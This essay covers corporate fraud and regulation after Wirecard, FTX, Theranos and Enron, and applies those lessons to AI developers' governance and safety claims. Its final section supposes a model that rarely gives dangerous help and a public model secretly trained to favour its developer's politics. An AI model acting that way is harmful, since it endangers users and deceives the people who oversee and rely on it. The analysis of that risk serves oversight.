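Listed companies must now have an audit committee, with one expert in accounting and another in auditing. Its members can get information from senior staff through the committee's chair, without waiting for the management board. At Wirecard, this would have let the supervisory board ask about the trust accounts without going through Markus Braun or Jan Marsalek. But Wirecard formed an audit committee in 2019, and the fraud continued for more than a year afterwards.

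The law also limits an audit firm to ten years with the same listed client. Extensions could previously stretch this to 20 years or more. A new firm, like KPMG at Wirecard, has no earlier opinions to defend. Italy had long required rotation after nine years, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found that auditors there became more cautious as the end of their term approached. But the limit would have come too late for Wirecard, because EY had approved its accounts for almost a decade and would have had to leave at about the time the company collapsed.

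An auditor of a listed company can now owe up to €16 million in damages for ordinary negligence, four times the old limit, and an unlimited amount for gross negligence. The €16 million limit is small next to the €1.9 billion missing at Wirecard, so investors in a similar fraud would have to prove gross negligence in court to recover most of their money.

The regulatory change after Wirecard was larger. Germany abolished the private panel that used to examine companies' accounts first, and since January 2022 BaFin has been solely responsible for these examinations. It can demand information from auditors and banks, search offices with a judge's permission and announce publicly that it is examining a company. The law also restricts share trading by BaFin employees. BaFin officials could no longer say, as in 2019, that another body was responsible. But BaFin still cannot compel a bank in Manila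 to answer and would need help from the Philippine authorities.

At least one case suggests that BaFin now treats critics differently. In 2021 Fraser Perring, one of the two short sellers behind the Zatarra report on Wirecard, accused the property group Adler of inflating its assets. In August 2022 BaFin announced that an Adler company had overvalued a building project in Düsseldorf by at least €170 million in its 2019 accounts. Adler disputed the finding, but either way BaFin had examined the company's figures, which it was very slow to do with Wirecard.

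### Cryptocurrency rules after FTX

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation addresses what happened at FTX most directly, although the European Commission proposed it in 2020, before FTX collapsed. It has applied to exchanges since December 2024, with a transition period that ended in July 2026. Exchanges need a licence, must keep customers' assets separate from their own, and may not use those assets for themselves. They must normally put customers' cash in a bank by the end of the next business day. FTX could not lawfully have left customers' dollars with Alameda under these rules.

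The regulation also bars an exchange from trading for its own profit on its own platform. But Alameda was legally a separate company, so a similar arrangement today would fall mainly under the rules on conflicts of interest, which require an exchange to prevent or manage conflicts and disclose them. Those rules depend on supervisors noticing that the affiliate has special privileges in the software.

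The United States has passed only part of its planned rules. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, covers stablecoins, digital tokens that promise to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back each token with cash or safe assets such as short-term government debt, and publish their reserves every month. An accounting firm examines the monthly report, and the chief executive and finance chief certify it, much as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027. It would not have done much about FTX, whose own token, FTT, was not a stablecoin and whose customers lost money because the exchange lent out their deposits.

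A second bill, the CLARITY Act, would cover exchanges and how they hold customers' assets. The House passed it in July 2025, but it suffered a "stinging defeat" in the Senate in September 2026, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that a motion to take up the bill failed by 49 votes to 50, which left it pending. Senator Cynthia Lummis accused the Democrats who opposed the motion of rejecting protection for customers, but the Senate did not vote separately on those provisions. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Four years after FTX failed, the United States still has no general federal law on how cryptocurrency exchanges must keep customers' assets.

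### Theranos and the private companies

Theranos prompted much less law. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule that would have gradually brought most laboratory-developed tests under its review. Such a review might have caught Theranos's device before patients used it. Laboratories sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because Congress had not given the agency that power. Laboratories can still sell most tests they design without federal approval of each one.

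Congress also did not require large private companies to publish accounts. An American company generally has to report to the SEC once it has more than $10 million of assets and either 2,000 registered shareholders or 500 who do not count as wealthy or professional investors. Staff who received their shares as pay are not counted, and a fund that pools many investors' money usually counts as one shareholder. A company can therefore raise tens of billions of dollars without having enough shareholders to trigger the requirement. In September 2026 the SEC considered proposals to open private markets to more ordinary investors, which could expose more of them to companies that publish as little as Theranos did.

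Sarbanes-Oxley largely did not apply to Theranos and FTX, which were private, or to Wirecard, which was German. This is weak evidence that the act works, because as far as anyone knows these companies did not choose their legal status to avoid it, and listed companies have also deceived investors since 2002. For example, the Chinese coffee chain Luckin invented about $300 million of sales in 2019, the year it listed on Nasdaq.

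Auditors of listed companies also still have a basic conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Directors now choose the auditor, which is better than leaving the choice to the finance chief. In 2011, the PCAOB considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms. The House voted 321 to 62 to forbid this, and the PCAOB dropped the idea. It also remains legal everywhere for founders to control their companies.

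### Which rules bind the AI developers

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). After Anthropic listed in November, OpenAI was the only one of the five developers not subject to the full rules for public companies.

| Developer | Certified accounts and an independent audit committee | Auditor's opinion on internal controls | Whistleblower protection under Sarbanes-Oxley |
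|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Required | Required every year | Yes |
| Meta | Required | Required every year | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Required, with up to a year to make the whole committee independent | From the report for 2027 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Required, with the same delay | From the report for 2027 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not required | Not required | No |

The delay for SpaceX and Anthropic is standard for newly listed companies, which need an auditor's opinion on internal controls only from their second annual report. Anthropic's first is therefore due in early 2028. On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic ticked the box for a "non-accelerated filer", a category that otherwise consists mostly of small companies, because it had not yet been listed for a year. It did not tick the box for an "emerging growth company", a status that lets companies with annual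 revenue below about $1.2 billion go without the auditor's opinion for up to five years.

OpenAI will probably stay outside these rules for some months. It has moved its listing to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had hoped for $30 billion, but investors showed less interest than expected. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Sam Altman has said the company will not rush to go public.

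Some laws apply to OpenAI even while it is private. It may not deceive investors who buy its shares privately, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act protects employees who report securities violations to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation applies to everyone, including private companies.

### When a safety claim becomes a securities matter

Securities laws protect investors, so they cover a developer's safety claims only if they are material. The Supreme Court treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding what to do with the shares.

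Suppose a developer falsely says that its new model passed a safety test for hacking ability. If the truth would delay a product expected to bring in a tenth of next year's revenue, the claim is almost certainly material to investors. The same false claim about a model used only by the company's own researchers might not be material, even if that model were more dangerous. Courts also tend to dismiss vague statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously, as too general for an investor to rely on.

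In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds, whose product hackers had used to break into government agencies. The next year a judge rejected the argument that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls, because those rules concern financial records. But he let the SEC pursue the claim that SolarWinds had published a misleading description of its security. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025, before trial. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable for lying about its safety tests but not, under the accounting rules, for having poor ones.

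A prospectus carries more risk for the company, because people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its current models help build the next ones. If that is right, a false statement about whether that work was under control would be easier to call material, because the business depends on it. No official has checked such statements, and the prospectus's cover page carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy.

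California's SB 53 goes further on this point than securities law. It forbids developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, whether or not an investor would care. It applies to OpenAI as well as the listed companies. But the law does not require an outside auditor to test those statements before the public relies on them.

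## Do these conditions predict fraud?

Laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley are based on the idea that weak boards, dependent auditors and unchecked executives make fraud more likely. Enron, Theranos, Wirecard and FTX cannot establish this by themselves, because people study them for having ended in fraud, a problem statisticians call selecting on the outcome. The four cases show which conditions existed at dishonest companies, but not how often honest companies have the same ones.

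### Companies with the same conditions and no known fraud

Google had several of these conditions when it went public in 2004. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held shares that carried ten votes per share, the company kept its technology secret, and its mission was to organise the world's information. Competition authorities have since brought large cases against Google, but nobody has shown that it invented revenue or hid debts.

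Epic Systems, whose software stores medical records for many American hospitals, matches Theranos more closely on these conditions. It is a private health-care company that does not publish its accounts, and it describes its purpose as helping people get well. Its founder, Judith Faulkner, has long held voting control. Epic has many critics, but it is not known to have committed fraud.

Apple under Steve Jobs is harder to classify as a company without fraud, because the answer depends on what one counts as fraud by the company. Apple was famously secretive, and Jobs presented the first iPhone in January 2007 using prototypes that tended to crash unless he followed a rehearsed sequence. That April, the SEC accused Apple's former general counsel of fraudulently backdating share options, which hid part of what the company was paying its executives. She settled without admitting the charge, and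 the SEC took no action against Jobs or Apple.

A company with no known fraud may also have an undetected one. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how much fraud goes undetected by comparing Arthur Andersen's clients with similar companies that had other auditors. After Enron collapsed, new auditors, journalists and short sellers examined Andersen's clients unusually closely. Based on how many more old frauds this exposed, the paper estimated that ordinary scrutiny was missing at least about two frauds in three. It concluded that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 percent.

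The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supports this, but if it is wrong, fraud is rarer than the estimate suggests. The estimate also includes alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, without proof of intent. Most of the frauds in the 10 percent estimate would be less serious than Enron's.

### What a single condition is worth

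The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2 percent of companies commit a major fraud, and founders have voting control at 80 percent of those companies and 40 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 companies, that gives the following totals.

| | Founder control | No founder control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major fraud | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No major fraud | 3,920 | 5,880 | 9,800 |
| Total | 4,080 | 5,920 | 10,000 |

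Of the 4,080 companies with founder control, 160 commit fraud, or about 3.9 percent. Finding that a company has founder control nearly doubles the chance that it is a fraud, but about 96 percent of these companies are honest. It is easy to confuse the chance that a company with a controlling founder is a fraud with the share of frauds that had a controlling founder, which is 80 percent.

A weak sign of fraud can still help an inspector decide which companies to examine. An inspector with time to examine 4,080 companies would cover 160 frauds by choosing companies with founder control, but only about 82 by choosing at random.

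### Why the conditions do not multiply

In the example, founder control doubles the odds of fraud from 2:98 to 4:98. A second condition would double them again if it were equally informative and independent of the first. Someone who kept multiplying the odds for a long enough list of conditions could make almost any company look guilty.

| Conditions found | Chance of fraud if they are independent | Chance of fraud if they always occur together |
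|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 14% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 40% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 72% | 3.9% |

The middle column is right only if, among both fraudulent and honest companies, those with one condition are no more likely to have the others. That is very unlikely, because the conditions often share a cause. At FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's voting control let him keep investors off the board, and without outside directors nobody could insist on proper controls or a single auditor for the whole group. These four conditions mostly reflect his control, so counting them as separate warnings would overstate the evidence.

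Real companies probably fall between the two columns. Suppose that 90 percent of the fraudulent companies with founder control also have a weak board, and so do 75 percent of the honest ones with founder control. Then 144 of the 3,084 companies with both conditions are fraudulent, or 4.7 percent. That is less than one percentage point higher than the rate for founder control alone.

Conditions can also be more dangerous together than the multiplication suggests. A good auditor may make up for a weak board, and vice versa, so the danger may rise sharply only when both are weak. Finding out how often this happens requires data on honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

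### Comparing fraudulent companies with similar ones

To test whether governance conditions predict fraud, researchers have paired each fraudulent company with a similar one that has no known fraud. Beasley (1994) did this for 75 American companies whose frauds began between 1979 and 1990, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between Corporate Governance and Management Fraud*. The companies in each pair traded on the same stock exchange, worked in the same or a related industry and were of similar size.

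Directors from outside management held 50 percent of the board seats at the fraudulent companies and 65 percent at the others. At the companies without fraud, outside directors had also served longer, 6.6 years on average against 3.8, and as a group they owned more of the shares. Only 27 percent of the fraudulent companies had an audit committee that met at least once in the year before the fraud, compared with 56 percent of the others. An audit committee that doesn't meet seems to do little, since *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition* (Beasley, 1996) found no significant effect from merely having one.

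These companies were far smaller than Enron. The typical fraudulent one had assets of about $11 million, and many had boards made up mostly of their own managers. Enron's board was almost entirely outsiders, so it would have done very well on this test.

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) did a larger study, *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, for COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. They identified 347 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud in cases from 1998 to 2007, and could compare the boards of 203 of them with those of similar companies. They found few differences, and some were the opposite of what one might expect. The accused companies' boards had slightly more members with accounting or finance experience. They also met more often, 7.7 times a year against 6.6, perhaps because the companies were in financial trouble.

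The table shows how useful some of these differences would be to an investor. The last column again uses the invented starting rate of 2 percent. The first row comes from Beasley's earlier study and the others from the COSO study.

| Condition | Fraudulent companies | Similar companies | Chance of fraud if it is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit committee that met in the past year | 73% | 44% | 3.3% |
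| Recent change of auditor | 26% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Founder is chief executive | 27% | 22% | 2.4% |
| Disclosed related-party transactions | 79% | 71% | 2.2% |
| Chief executive also chairs the board | 70% | 68% | 2.1% |

The differences for founders and for chief executives who chair the board were small enough to be due to chance. The study also did not directly measure voting control, which a founder who is chief executive may not have. Some research on companies that had to correct their accounts finds a higher risk where the chief executive comes from the founding family, so founders may matter somewhat more than the table suggests.

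A change of auditor is the strongest sign in the table, but it would not have helped detect the fraud at Enron or Wirecard, which kept the same auditors for years. Related-party transactions are a weak sign because most honest companies have them too. At Enron, an investor would have needed details that don't fit in a yes-or-no column: who ran Andrew Fastow's partnerships, what he earned from them and whether anyone had checked the prices.

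The earlier gap in board membership seems to have narrowed partly because the main American stock exchanges tightened their requirements for directors after a 1999 report on audit committees. Among frauds that began from 1991 to 1999, managers held 32 percent of board seats at the fraudulent companies and 28 percent at the companies they were compared with. For frauds from 2001 to 2004, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Beasley and colleagues caution that they had only 52 pairs of companies for the later period, too few to detect a small difference reliably.

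Outside directors may still be useful. If a rule gives every company a similar board and that reduces fraud everywhere, a comparison between companies under the rule will not show the benefit. But an investor learns little from seeing that a listed company has an independent board, because nearly all of them do.

Wider research still links independent directors to less misconduct. *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud* (Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma, 2004) found less fraud from 1978 to 2001 at American companies with more independent directors. Neville, Byron and colleagues combined 135 studies from more than 20 countries and found that independent boards were generally associated with less misconduct, especially in countries with little corruption. The link was strongest for independent audit committees, according to Lehigh University's *First Global Meta-Analysis of Board Independence*. However,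 companies that choose independent directors may also be better run in other ways, so the directors may not explain all of the difference.

Undetected fraud affects all of this research. If 10 percent of companies commit fraud and a third of those are caught, about 7 percent of the supposedly honest companies have committed fraud too. That would be about five of the 75 in Beasley's study, which weakens the comparison only slightly. The problem is more serious for conditions that help to hide fraud, such as threats against employees, because they will look less dangerous than they are. The research on whistleblowers has the same problem.

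The studies also focus more on whether a fraud happened than on how bad it became, and the median fraud in the COSO sample was only about $12 million. The studies may therefore understate the effect of conditions that mainly prolong a fraud, as voting control may have done at Theranos.

### Is the leader or the system to blame?

*The Dark Pyramid*, by Peter Stephenson, Richard Bolden and Morgen Witzel (*British Journal of Management*), argues that people learn too little from corporate scandals because they focus on villains. The paper studies Enron, Theranos, Wirecard and Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. It looks beyond each company's leaders to its culture, its outside advisers and investors, and its regulators.

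University of Exeter researchers give the example of the financial analysts who recommended Enron's shares. An independent analyst testified after the bankruptcy that these analysts had all the information they needed to challenge the accounts, but that their employers were competing for Enron's business (*'Making villains' ignores wider truth behind corporate scandals*). Replacing Kenneth Lay or Jeffrey Skilling would not have changed that incentive. The researchers also blame journalists who celebrated Elizabeth Holmes as a visionary and later attributed Theranos's failure solely to her personal faults.

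The argument helps rebut the idea that boards need only avoid hiring bad people. But the study also chose its cases by their outcome. Companies that never commit fraud also have auditors who depend on their fees, admiring journalists and optimistic investors. The researchers suggest that their framework could help organisations spot risks earlier. Testing this would require applying the framework to a mix of companies that had and hadn't failed, without knowing which were which.

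Stephenson goes further and says that what Holmes did at Theranos was in some way no different from what Jobs did at Apple, because both exaggerated and hoped to catch up. He is right that overpromising is weak evidence of fraud, since so many successful founders do it. But his comparison leaves out that Apple's customers received a working iPhone about six months after the fragile demonstration, while Theranos gave patients unreliable blood test results. Optimism also can't explain why Theranos put drug companies' logos on its own reports.

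John Ray, who worked on both the Enron and FTX bankruptcies, told Congress in *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022) that nearly all the large failures he had handled shared features such as gross mismanagement, too much debt, weak internal controls, failed audits or insufficient board governance. At FTX he found "absolute concentration of control" in a very small group of inexperienced people, and the worst failure of controls of his career.

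When asked at the hearing to compare the companies, Ray stressed their differences. He described Enron's crimes as "highly orchestrated financial machinations" by sophisticated people and FTX's as "old-fashioned embezzlement", Banking Dive reported. FTX kept its books with QuickBooks, a program for small businesses, and its staff handled expenses over Slack, sometimes with emojis. Bankman-Fried signed one loan from Alameda as both lender and borrower.

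A simple checklist would have flagged FTX, which lacked a finance department, a proper board and a full list of its own bank accounts. Enron had all the usual committees and approval forms, so it would have passed a checklist of whether these existed. Ray's list of shared features is also limited, because courts and creditors call him in after a collapse and he rarely sees the badly run companies that survive.

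### What is different about AI developers

The leading AI developers sell products that outsiders can try. Any customer can give Claude or ChatGPT a problem and check the answer, whereas nobody outside Theranos could buy its device and compare it with a conventional analyser. Researchers and competitors test the models constantly. Large companies pay for them, and an outside firm audits the revenue at the listed developers. These checks would make an invented business like Wirecard's Asian one much harder to maintain.

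Real products do not rule out fraud, however. Enron owned pipelines, Wirecard processed real payments in Europe, and FTX ran a popular exchange that earned fees. Each deceived people about something its customers could not see. A user can't tell from a chatbot's good code whether its developer can afford its computing contracts. Heavy scrutiny does not rule out fraud either, since many analysts followed Enron and Wirecard and most recommended the shares.

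The misconduct that people fear most at AI developers also differs from financial fraud. A developer might misstate how dangerous its models are, or its leaders might misuse the power that the models give them. Financial fraud tends to reach a point where it can't continue. FTX's customers asked for their money, Wirecard's auditor asked two banks about an account, and Enron's lenders and trading partners lost confidence. A false safety claim may never reach such a point, because the company's accounts can balance, it can pay its bills, and its model can go on serving customers well.

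Volkswagen is a better example of this danger than Wirecard because its cars and profits were real. From 2008 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution properly only during the test. The deception lasted until 2015 and involved about 11 million cars worldwide. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads and got far higher readings than the official ones. Creditors and auditors would have had no reason to make that measurement.

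Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of every 10 million. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. A developer whose model handles a billion conversations could find about 100 cases in its records. The developer can therefore know that a reassuring statement is false long before anyone else.

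Misuse of power may be even harder to detect. A founder might use an unreleased model to spy on critics, or have staff secretly train a public model to favour the company's political interests. Investors might lose nothing, and might even gain from higher profits, so they would have little reason to complain. Founder control could matter more here than in accounting fraud, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss has less to fear from colleagues who find out.

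Nobody has assembled a matched sample of AI developers that misstated their safety, and five companies would be too few for one. Researchers therefore cannot put a reliable percentage on the risk at OpenAI or Anthropic, or simply use the figures for accounting fraud instead. A recent change of auditor, the best sign of fraud in the COSO study, would reveal little about a hidden test result. It matters more whether evaluators can choose which records to examine, and whether an employee who has seen the result can report it without losing their job.
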